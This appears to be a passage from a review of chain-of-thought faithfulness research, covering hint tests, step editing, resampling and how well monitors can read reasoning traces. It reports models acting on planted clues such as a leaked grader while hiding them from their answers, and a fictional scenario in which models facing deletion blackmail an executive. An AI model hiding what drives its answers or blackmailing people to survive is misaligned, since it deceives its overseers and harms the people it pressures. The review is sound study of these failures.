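| Where the clue-related words appear | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
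| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Models differed even more on this measure. The reasoning-only share was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained a clue-related word, although 93% of its reasoning traces did.

The word search is crude because some of its terms, such as "consistent" for the consistency clue and "source" for metadata, also turn up in reasoning that has nothing to do with a clue. A trace of several thousand words is also more likely to contain these terms than a short answer is. In *Lie to Me*, Young describes the gap as suppression, but a short answer leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning, so the gap alone doesn't show that models single out the clue. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses most of the disclosures.

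One of R1's transcripts in the thirty-model replication shows how this can happen. The question is about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, understands that she will die, and shows no sign of depression. R1's reasoning repeatedly concludes that doctors should respect her refusal, which is option C. It also mentions the leaked grader, which accepts only B, a court-appointed guardian. At one point R1 writes "I'll go with that, but I need to reason", then the reasoning returns to C and ends there. The reply picks B on the grounds that a guardian would ensure an independent evaluation, and it never mentions the grader.

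### Disagreement over what counts as a mention

Claude Opus 4.8 classified R1's reasoning as crediting the clue, because the reasoning favored C and switched to B only after citing the grader. Claude 3 Opus classified it as not crediting the clue, because it argued against relying on the grader. Both readings are defensible, and a mention rate combines thousands of such judgments.

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared two ways of judging the same 10,276 traces. The overall rate was 69.7% with Sonnet as the judge and 82.6% with a phrase search combined with a panel. The gap was largest for sycophancy, where 883 traces passed only the second method and two passed only Sonnet's. The main reason is that the phrase search accepts any reference to the professor, whereas Young asked Sonnet whether the answer depended on the clue. The models' rankings also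 changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and seventh by the other.

Young also gives 74.4% for the phrase search alone, but his figures for the separate clues imply about 82%, so the 74.4% is best set aside. The other two methods still support his point that rates from studies with different judges aren't comparable. A difference of 10 points between two models may come entirely from the judge. The finding that models often fail to disclose a clue is better supported, since both methods count hundreds of switched answers with no acknowledgment of the clue.

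### When an unnamed hint shapes the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava question whether failing to mention the hint shows that a model's reasoning is unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they first reproduced the usual result on three small models, finding that at least 80% of the traces behind switched answers did not mention the hint. They then applied other measures to the same traces.

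One test replaces the whole trace with three dots and counts the trace as faithful if the answer changes, since the trace was then contributing something. In many settings, more than 20% of the traces that didn't mention the hint were faithful by this test, and in one setting 60% were. Another test trains the model to forget a single step and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, of the traces that didn't mention the hint and could be tested this way, at least half contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

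They also estimated how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning trace. Let *p*(question, trace) be the probability that the model picks the hinted option given a question and trace.

- Direct effect = *p*(question with clue, original trace) − *p*(plain question, original trace)
- Indirect effect = *p*(plain question, trace written under the clue) − *p*(plain question, original trace)

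Suppose the model picks the hinted option 5% of the time with the plain question and its original trace. Adding the clue but keeping that trace raises this to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Pairing the plain question with the trace that the clue prompted gives 35%, an indirect effect of 30 points, even though that trace never names the clue. With a professor's opinion as the clue, Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt contained an answer key, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. With the answer key, the traces of Qwen-3-32B, a bigger reasoning model, instead made it less likely to pick the hinted option.

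These results show that reasoning can affect the answer even when it doesn't mention the hint, but not that it correctly describes how the model reached that answer. If the hint is that a professor favors C and the model writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor, that argument can raise the probability of C in later runs of the network. The indirect effect would be positive, but a reader would still be wrong about why the argument favored C. Lindsey and colleagues found something close to this when they traced a trigonometry problem inside a model. The model had worked backward from a planted answer to an intermediate value that fitted it.

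Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models omit clues partly because any short text is incomplete. They sampled 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* replies that followed the clue would mention it. For the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4b's chance was close to 90% with 16 replies, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. Extra replies barely raised the chance for answer keys or black squares. So some models can disclose a clue they usually leave out, but this is little use to someone who sees one reply and doesn't know there was a clue.

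Their judge was also weak. Measured against the researchers' own labels, it caught only 31% of the traces that mentioned the clue, and only 36% of the traces it flagged mentioned the clue. They repeated the first two measures on traces that contained none of the clue's words and reached the same conclusions.

### Clues too complex to use silently

Most of the clues in these experiments give the answer directly, so a model can use them without writing anything down. The theory of serial computation predicts that models will disclose a clue more often when it takes work to use. METR tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B.

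METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One is a record of a software change that gives the expected answer as the length of a string of Latin filler text plus 4,002. The string has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model that can't count them in one run has to work out the answer in writing. METR also replaced multiple-choice questions with competition mathematics problems that have whole-number answers, and kept only those the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer was almost certainly due to the clue. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR tested each model on them without reasoning and counted those it solved at most 1% of the time.

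METR examined 21,272 traces involving clues that needed written reasoning and found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem.

The result depends on accepting either form of disclosure. When METR counted only explicit mentions, models were unreliable even with complex clues. In one of METR's hypothetical examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace attributes the multiplication to a dream, later adds 7, and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in its relaxed sense because the trace includes all the steps. It isn't faithful by the definition used here, because it misstates where the steps came from. METR established that the calculation appears in the text when the model needs the text to do it, as the theory predicts.

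METR then tested whether a reader could tell from the trace that the model had used a clue. It used OpenAI's o3 as the detector and showed it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector correctly identified 99.3% of the traces in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It still identified about 99% of clue use when the clue was simple enough for the model to use without writing about it. A trace that doesn't mention a clue can still look nothing like a real attempt at the problem. However, the conditions favored detection, because METR's prompts pressed the models to use the clues, and the traces without clues came from different prompts and easier problems.

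### What a mention rate measures

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount is still a dangerous risk. They are right when someone relies on a single trace. The best model in *Lie to Me* credited the clue in 89.9% of switched answers, so its reasoning failed to do so in about one in ten, and the text may give no sign of which ones. Someone who monitors thousands of traces for signs of trouble can tolerate more omissions, as long as enough of the traces contain such signs.

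In either use, the rate measures only how often a model discloses one influence that the researchers already know about, among answers that this influence changed. The rest of a trace can be accurate or inaccurate whether or not it mentions the professor, so the rate doesn't measure faithfulness as a whole. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* also includes cases in which the model keeps its correct answer despite a misleading clue, and finds that many models don't mention the clue in those cases either. This is weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because a trace doesn't need to report a clue that had no effect.

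A system can even get a perfect score without improving the reasoning. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a system can reach 100% by removing a clue that the explanation doesn't credit and answering again. The answer then returns to what it was without the clue, so the case is no longer counted. This removes the hidden influence, which is useful, but it only works for an influence that someone has thought to look for.

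Most uses of a model involve influences that nobody planted. METR expects displayed reasoning to be least informative about simple influences, such as an applicant's membership of a protected group when a model screens résumés, because the model can act on them without writing out any steps. The easy clues in the standard hint test most closely resemble these influences, and models leave them out of their reasoning most often.

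## Experiments that alter the written steps and watch the answer

Some experiments change the model's written reasoning, rather than the prompt as in a hint test, to see whether the answer changes too. In the triangle problem, for example, an experimenter could change step 4 to read 25 + 144 = 196.

### Four ways to damage a chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests that later studies still build on. The tests used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and a 175-billion-parameter chat model whose chains of thought averaged four sentences.

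| What the researchers did | What they wanted to rule out |
|---|---|
| Cut the text after each sentence and collected a forced answer | The model had settled on its answer before it wrote the rest |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model write the rest again | The same |
| Replaced the text with rows of dots | Extra tokens help, whatever they say |
| Had a model reword the text without seeing the question | The exact wording carries a hidden code |

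In one question, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the altered step and got 6%. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose another wrong answer, 4.67%.

Filler dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely changed it. So for this model, neither the extra tokens nor information encoded in the exact wording explained why reasoning helped. However, Brauer and colleagues found that some large newer models do gain from filler.

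Results from the other two tests varied widely by task. In the table, a score of 0 means that the answer never changed, wherever the researchers cut or corrupted the text. Higher scores mean that the answer depended more on the text.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score, text cut | Score, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
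| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer on more than 60% of the algebra problems (AQuA) but on fewer than 10% of the school science questions. A model can also depend on its written reasoning without gaining much accuracy from it. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

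Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after the answer is fixed can still be faithful. They had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so their tests could only rule out particular ways of being unfaithful.

### What the early result on model size measured

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" compares models of different sizes by how often each gives the same answer with and without reasoning, a measure that requires less computation. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the two answers agreed more often as the models got larger and as the sums got easier. The paper concludes that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

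Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a flaw in measuring unfaithfulness by how often a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. A weak model that always picks option A gives the same answer both ways, so it appears to ignore its reasoning. They corrected for this by dividing the rate of agreement by the rate at which the model, without reasoning, picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The smallest models they tested then no longer looked unfaithful, although in the Llama 2 family the larger models still scored as less faithful.

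The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction), so Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures faithfulness at all. Some of that correlation comes from the correction itself, which divides by how often a model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. With four options, a model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1, while a model that always answers correctly picks the same letter only a quarter of the time and scores 1/0.25 = 4. Their doubt is still justified, because agreement shows only that a model can reach the same answer without its written reasoning, and more capable models can do this more often.

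### Changing one step and making the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, developed a more direct test:

1. Take a question that the model answered correctly in at least three steps.
2. Change one step, about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. Delete everything after that step.
4. Make the model continue from there.

Suppose a step reads "She buys 3 more apples", followed by 5 + 3 = 8, and the researchers change the 3 to a 7 and the total to 12. The model can ignore the error and continue with 8 apples, correct it by pointing out that the problem says 3, or follow it and continue with 12. Jia and Mu had the model continue in the same reply because a new question at the end would make it more likely to start over.

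They applied the test to Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, and sorted 21,238 continuations. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it | Followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
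| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The model followed errors more often on the sets it found harder, but the type of error also differed between sets. On GSM8K the researchers changed numbers and arithmetic operations, while on the other two sets they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the type of edit, they tested the missing combinations of the two, using multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard as the hard task.

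| Type of edit | Followed on GSM8K | Followed on hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed numbers or operations | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Difficulty matters in both rows, but much more in the first. The type of edit also matters a great deal on the hard task, where the gap is 46 points. But Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and only 0.8% to the type of edit. These figures overstate how well they separated the two factors. The hardest of their four difficulty levels contained only number edits, so the analysis could attribute the large effect of those edits to difficulty. Difficulty still accounted for 97.1% when they merged that level with the rest of BIG-Bench Hard, but the table is a better guide to how the two factors combine.

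Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence, because they all had the same format and the same kinds of misleading text. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. The size of a numerical error made little difference. On the hard arithmetic, the model followed 68.1% of errors that added one to a number and 66.4% of those that doubled it.

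### How far to trust the three categories

An AI judge sorted the cases that simple rules could not. Jia and Mu then had it re-sort all 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, using four versions of its instructions. The share it classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The classifications differed mainly when a model used the right number without comment, which can be read as either ignoring the error or silently correcting it. The table's split between ignoring and correcting is therefore not reliable.

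The share of continuations that followed the error could not have changed, because the judge saw only continuations that had not followed it. Two people provided a more informative check by labeling 500 continuations without seeing the original labels. They agreed with each other in every case on whether the model had followed the error, and their labels matched the published ones on that point 96.2% of the time.

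The 40.9% figure for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. In a random sample of 60 continuations from all three sets, the annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the published labels. The automatic scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong when they were words or option letters. The annotators' rates for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the three sets did not change.

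Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed errors more often, in 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of cases. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed them in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu suggest that training for reasoning gave it a habit of checking. But they edited the numbered steps that this model writes after its thinking has ended, so the result is weak evidence about the thinking itself.

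Reading the text can be informative even on easy tasks. METR's detector could nearly always identify from the trace that a model had used a clue, even a simple one. Jia and Mu therefore go too far when they further argue that the text is uninformative on easy tasks because it doesn't drive the answer.

### Do larger models rely on their text less?

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) seems to have reached the opposite conclusion to Lanham and colleagues. The models had to track four lettered boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one of these written arrangements with a different one and let the model continue.

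Suppose the boxes start as A B C D. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D, and swapping 2 and 3 then gives B C A D. If the experimenter changes the first result to D A C B, a model that relies on the altered line will answer D C A B. The line looks ordinary, so a model can detect the change only by redoing the first swap.

The table gives results for the Qwen3 models that had been through post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

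| Parameters | Followed the altered step | Followed it, when the model's own steps up to there were right | Solved two swaps without writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.8% | 43.5% | 8.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 86.1% | 23.3% |
| 4 billion | 91.3% | 91.2% | 46.3% |
| 8 billion | 94.1% | 94.1% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58.3% |

Reliance also rose with size in the Gemma 3 family, from 27% to 98%, and in Llama 3, from 7% to 73%. Across all 25 models, it correlated almost perfectly with how accurately they wrote the steps (*r* = 0.99). Much of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an altered arrangement forward either. The third column partly corrects for this, and reliance still rose with size among the 12 models that could do the task reasonably well. The evidence on size comes from 16 of the 25 models. It excludes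 eight versions of OLMo 2, which never learned the task well enough, and a compressed copy of a Qwen3 model.

Xin attributes the conflict with the earlier result to the choice of task. Large models can answer many exam questions without written steps, so they need the steps less there. On problems with four or more swaps, no model working without steps did noticeably better than the 4% accuracy expected from guessing, as the theory of serial computation predicts.

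The study's own figures show that the choice of task explains much of the conflict. Qwen3-14B solved nearly every problem when it wrote the steps, so its answers with and without steps agree about as often as it succeeds without them, which is 58% of the time for two swaps but only 4% for longer lists. Lanham and colleagues used this rate of agreement to compare models of different sizes, and by that measure the same model relies on its written steps far less on the short problems.

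The two studies also differ in that Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes measured how often models need their written reasoning, while Xin's measured how often they use it. A model may use its text even when it can do without it. Qwen3-14B could solve 58% of two-swap problems without writing anything, yet it followed the altered step in 99.6% of 1,800 problems. Of these, 300 had two swaps, and even if all the exceptions were among those 300, it followed the altered step in at least 97% of them.

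The kind of error also matters. Xin cites a study of 13 models in which larger models lost much less accuracy than smaller ones when researchers inserted errors into mathematical working. The question in such problems still contains the right numbers, so a capable model can recalculate from them. In the box task, recovering from a false arrangement takes as much work as starting again.

Xin's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3's thinking mode was off during the experiment. A larger model that could track many swaps in a single run might behave differently.

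### Changing the text or the activations

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compares editing a written step, which changes what the model reads, with changing only the model's internal activity. The questions required two to six lookups in a list of facts about invented names. For example, the list might state that the guard of Bolvi is Grunkum and the rival of Grunkum is Tesk. When asked for the rival of Bolvi's guard, the model writes "Grunkum" as its first step and then answers "Tesk".

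In the text test, the researchers replaced Grunkum with another name from the list. In the other test, called activation patching, they kept the written name but replaced the model's internal values at its position with values from a run in which the model had written the other name. In both tests, the facts determined which new answer should follow, and a case counted only if the model gave that answer.

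For Qwen3-4B, text edits produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patches in 76.9%. Patches at random positions did so in about 11%. The gap between text edits and patches was largest on the easiest questions, at 20 points for questions with two lookups and 7 points for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate dependence and that their scores are best treated as upper bounds.

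The advice is sensible, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Patching the relevant fact in the prompt should nearly always change the answer, but it did so in only 83% of cases. Some patches may therefore have failed because the technique is weak. A patch in a middle layer also leaves the original word in place for earlier layers, while a text edit changes it for all of them. A model normally uses a chain of thought by rereading its own words, so an effect that works through rereading is a real form of dependence.

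The study also complicates the pattern that Jia and Mu found, because it shows that a harder problem does not always make a model depend more on its steps. Qwen3-4B's rate under patching stayed between 75% and 79% however many lookups a question needed. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's rate fell from 68% at two lookups to 30% at six.

### Depending on the steps that the text gives as reasons

A model can depend heavily on its written steps in a way that doesn't match the logic they show. In the triangle problem, step 6 adds three sides and needs only one earlier step, step 5, which supplies the 13. If the wording of step 2 also affects what the model writes in step 6, a reader would have no reason to expect that from the text.

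Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure this mismatch. Another language model first maps which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then calculate two quantities from the probabilities that the original model assigns to the next step:

- *a* is how far the probabilities shift when the model sees the needed steps as well as the question.
- *b* is how much further they shift when it also sees all the other earlier steps.

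The unfaithful share is *b*/(*a* + *b*). To check whether this measure responds to a hidden influence, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B the answer to each problem and told it not to mention this. On competition mathematics, the unfaithful share for the final answer rose slightly, from 3.1% to 5.0%.

Across five models, this share was higher when the model was less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. It showed no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful. The link with uncertainty may partly result from how the share is measured, because if the needed steps already make a model sure of its answer, the remaining steps can't shift its probabilities much.

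Liu and colleagues also deleted the steps that their map showed as not leading to the answer, and had the models answer again. Such steps made up nearly a quarter of the text in Qwen3-30B's solutions to the competition problems. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The deleted steps may still have affected individual answers, since some could have improved while others got worse.

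### What an edited step cannot show

When editing a step doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used that step, or it may have used the original and caught the error in the altered version. In the apple problem, the model may well have taken the 8 from its own text the first time. After the edit, the 12 conflicts with the question, so the model recalculates. Researchers who see the same answer may conclude that the step had no influence. The 94.5% for GSM8K is therefore not the share of steps that had no influence on the original answers.

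Barez and colleagues treat silent correction as evidence that a model reached its answer through computation beyond the written steps. This is right when the model made the error itself, because a reader who followed those steps would get a different answer. When an experimenter inserted the error, a silent correction shows only that the model can recover from interference, not how it produced its answer without interference.

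An answer that follows an inserted error is also ambiguous, because the model may have deferred to an assertion rather than reasoned from a false step. When Jia and Mu inserted misleading text into Llama's arithmetic solutions, 97.7% of the continuations were empty. The model took a sentence such as "It is definitively the case that the answer is X" as its final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu counted these cases as following the error but left them out of their main results because the model had deferred to the assertion.

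The model would also probably not have written the altered text itself. Jia and Mu acknowledge this, but point out that models increasingly work with wrong material from elsewhere, such as search results, the output of other programs or the reasoning of another AI agent. Their test is directly relevant to those situations, but less informative about reasoning that a model wrote entirely by itself.

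*Thought Branches* (2025) tested whether the source of an inserted sentence changes its effect, using scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. The researchers chose a meaning, then either wrote a sentence expressing it themselves or reran the model from that point in its reasoning until it produced one. The handwritten sentences usually had almost no effect on what the model did next. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and more often in the expected direction. A sentence that seems to have no effect in an editing test may therefore belong to a line of thought that does influence the model when it arises naturally.

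## Experiments that rerun the model from each step

An experimenter who edits a step may insert text that the model would never have written. Rerunning avoids this problem because the experimenter keeps the trace unchanged up to some point, deletes the rest, and has the model finish it many times. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the endings differ. The share that reach a given answer estimates how likely that answer was at that point.

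### The advantage of a step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, apply the method to every step of a trace:

1. Note the final answer that the model gave.
2. Cut the text just before a step and have the model complete it 50 times.
3. Record the share of completions that end in the noted answer.
4. Repeat with the cut just after the step.

The step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the change in the probability of that answer:

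advantage = *P*(answer, given the text including the step) − *P*(answer, given the text before it).

If 20 of 50 completions started just before the step reach the model's eventual answer, and 35 of 50 started just after it do, the step's estimated advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. A negative advantage means the step made that answer less likely. Researchers can also calculate the advantage for the correct answer instead of the one the model gave.

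One reasoning trace, on a competition geometry problem, contains two similar sentences hundreds of lines in. The first is "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup. Let me check again." It had no effect on the probability of the final answer. The second, 85 steps later, is "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." It raised the probability from about 52% to 94%, because the model had given one point's coordinate the wrong sign and now found the mistake. Du and colleagues consider it impossible to tell from the text alone which sentence matters more. That is slightly overstated, since the second sentence names a specific possible error, but a reader could hardly have guessed the size of the difference.

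### Separating real changes from chance

Fifty completions give only a rough estimate. Du and colleagues calculate that, when the probability is near one half, comparing two neighboring cuts can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or more. Detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 completions at each cut.

They therefore look for stretches of the trace over which the probability stays level, and pool the completions within each stretch. A stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 completions. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the level changes there by more than 10 points, and if the change can be traced to that one step. To check the method, they split the completions in half and applied it to each half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps they selected with one half passed again with the other, compared with 10% to 36% when they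 simply compared neighboring cuts.

The third requirement makes the count conservative. It excludes about a quarter of the changes that are large enough to qualify, because the data can't place them at a single step. In simulations where the probability rose evenly over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the whole rise to one step 81% of the time. Gradual rises appear to be uncommon in the real traces, but they are more common in long ones.

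### Few steps change the likely answer

Du and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 180 math problems from six sets. They mostly turned off thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of thought before its reply, so the reasoning was in the reply itself. In the main test set for the smallest model, 1.8% of steps were consequential. With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, or one or two steps in a trace of 300.

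Whether a response contained a consequential step depended heavily on the problem's difficulty. Nearly all responses to problems from AIME, a hard high-school competition, contained at least one. Fewer did on the easier sets GSM8K and MATH500, where the model was often likely to give the same answer whatever it wrote next.

The researchers also tracked how the probability of the *correct* answer changed over each response. They counted it as high if at least 32 of 50 completions were correct, and measured the share of responses in which it was high from the first step to the last. Turning on thinking mode raised this share from 24% to 61% for the smallest model. Increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters raised it from 25% to 39%. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

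That conclusion goes too far, because each completion from the first cut includes all the reasoning that the model goes on to write. A high probability at the start therefore means that the model will usually work its way to the right answer, not that it already has the answer. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would be a better test of whether it did. The 61% is also probably somewhat high, because the researchers left out the longest thinking responses, about a fifth of the total, and these may well have been the ones where the model struggled.

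Few of the model's wrong answers were likely from the start and stayed likely throughout, 1% to 3% with thinking off and 12.4% with it on. With thinking off, about half of the wrong answers became likely in one sudden jump, often at the step that stated the answer. With thinking on, 59% became likely gradually.

### A necessary step can have zero advantage

In the triangle problem, step 4 gives *c*² = 169. Nearly every completion from there will take the square root and write 13, so the probability of the answer 30 is about the same before and after step 5. The advantage of step 5 is therefore close to zero, even though the model may need the 13 to work out the perimeter.

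Du and colleagues prove a formula that explains this. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes a given step at that point. Let *L* be how much more likely the answer is after that step than after the alternatives the model might have written instead. Then

advantage = (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Suppose the model has a 95% chance of giving the answer after the step and a 45% chance after any alternative, so *L* is 50 points. If the model writes the step half the time, the step's advantage is 25 points. If the model writes it nine times out of ten, the advantage falls to 5 points, and the step no longer counts as consequential. The step changes the answer's probability by the same amount in both cases, but its advantage is smaller in the second because the model was almost sure to write it.

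The same would apply to a model that tracks swaps almost perfectly, such as Qwen3-14B in Xin's experiment with lettered boxes. Rerunning it would probably reveal no consequential rows in its table, although the model needs those rows on long lists. Researchers use editing tests to find steps that the answer depends on, and rerunning to find points where the outcome was still open. Du and colleagues call a response with no consequential step "uninformative", a label that is easy to misread because every step in the response may be necessary.

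### Reruns with a planted cue

Du and colleagues also combined reruns with a hint test. They chose 100 online posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and where other users had clearly voted that they were. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, judged each post with and without a hint saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. The model sided with the poster in 37 cases without the hint and 95 with it.

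The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. It also fell sharply among posts where the model had sided with the author anyway. In one response, the model cites the expert's opinion in its reasoning and concludes from it that the answer is B. In a hint test, this would count as crediting the cue. But the probability of B was close to 100% from the first step, so even the sentence about the expert had no measurable advantage.

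The reasoning may still have had an influence. The cue stayed in the prompt during every rerun, so it could have steered each new chain of thought in the same direction. To find out what the text contributes, *Thought Branches*, like Zaman and Srivastava, moved reasoning written under a hint to a prompt without one. The hint was a professor's opinion in favor of a wrong option. The traces came from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and never mentioned the hint. For each of 40 exam questions, the researchers pasted longer and longer portions of a trace into the hint-free prompt and had the model finish 100 times from each point.

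The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually as the researchers pasted in more of the text, without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces where the model had seen the hint, which suggests that the model reconsidered less. *Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process rather than a justification for an answer the model had already chosen. The evidence supports this for the selected cases, but the researchers picked questions on which the hint worked and one suitable trace for each.

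The paper found a similar pattern in hiring decisions. Qwen3-8B read the same résumé under different names and decided whether to offer an interview. Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in such reasoning. But across eight résumés, a statistical analysis attributed an average of 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between Black women and White men to which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning. One common kind described the candidate as overqualified, which made rejection more likely. The analysis is correlational, and its result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. It suggests that comparing hundreds of traces may reveal a bias that nobody could detect in one.

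### Which kinds of sentence matter

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compare the distribution of answers before and after a sentence, using 100 completions at each point. They measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. They discard reruns in which the model replaces the sentence with one that means nearly the same thing. This partly addresses the problem of steps that the model writes almost every time, but the estimate becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

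Unlike advantage, the divergence does not show whether a sentence raises or lowers the chance of the correct answer. It can be large when a sentence moves the model from one wrong answer to another, even if the chance of the correct answer stays the same. Du and colleagues prefer advantage for this reason.

One problem in *Thought Anchors* is to find how many bits, or binary digits, the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. As the model pursued its first idea, its chance of ending up correct fell. Then, in sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. Much later it found 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 bits, and eventually explained why 20 was wrong. Forcing the model to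 answer at sentence 13 doesn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model had a good plan by then but not yet the answer.

In 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model, sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt mattered more on average than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations, although calculations were the most common type. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. This is plausible, since a model's choice of plan usually varies more between runs than its arithmetic does.

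The same method can measure how one sentence affects another. In a problem about page numbers, the model wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This raised the probability of several later sentences in which the model checked its work by 25 to 32 percentage points. The checks didn't catch the model's error, which was counting 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

If a rerun omits a sentence, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, which makes the sentence seem unimportant. *Thought Branches*, by largely the same researchers, addresses this by resampling whenever the idea comes back. The researchers call the number of attempts needed to remove the idea the sentence's resilience, and they measure the sentence's effect only in completions where the idea never returns.

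They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company is about to wipe an AI system, and the system learns from emails that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. Sentences about the system's survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on what the model did. Removing sentences planning the threat had a much larger effect.

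The survival sentences therefore look more like rationalization than a cause. But the model still reads in the prompt that the company will wipe the system, so a self-preservation motive could influence it without appearing in its text. The paper presents this as a null result and does not claim to rule out such a motive.

The studies agree less about self-checks. Du and colleagues found that in correct responses without thinking mode, expressions of doubt and self-checks were consequential more often than other types of step. In *Thought Anchors*, self-checks had relatively low importance. Its models were distilled from a reasoning model and may routinely check their work even when nothing is wrong.

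### Finding the important steps from the text

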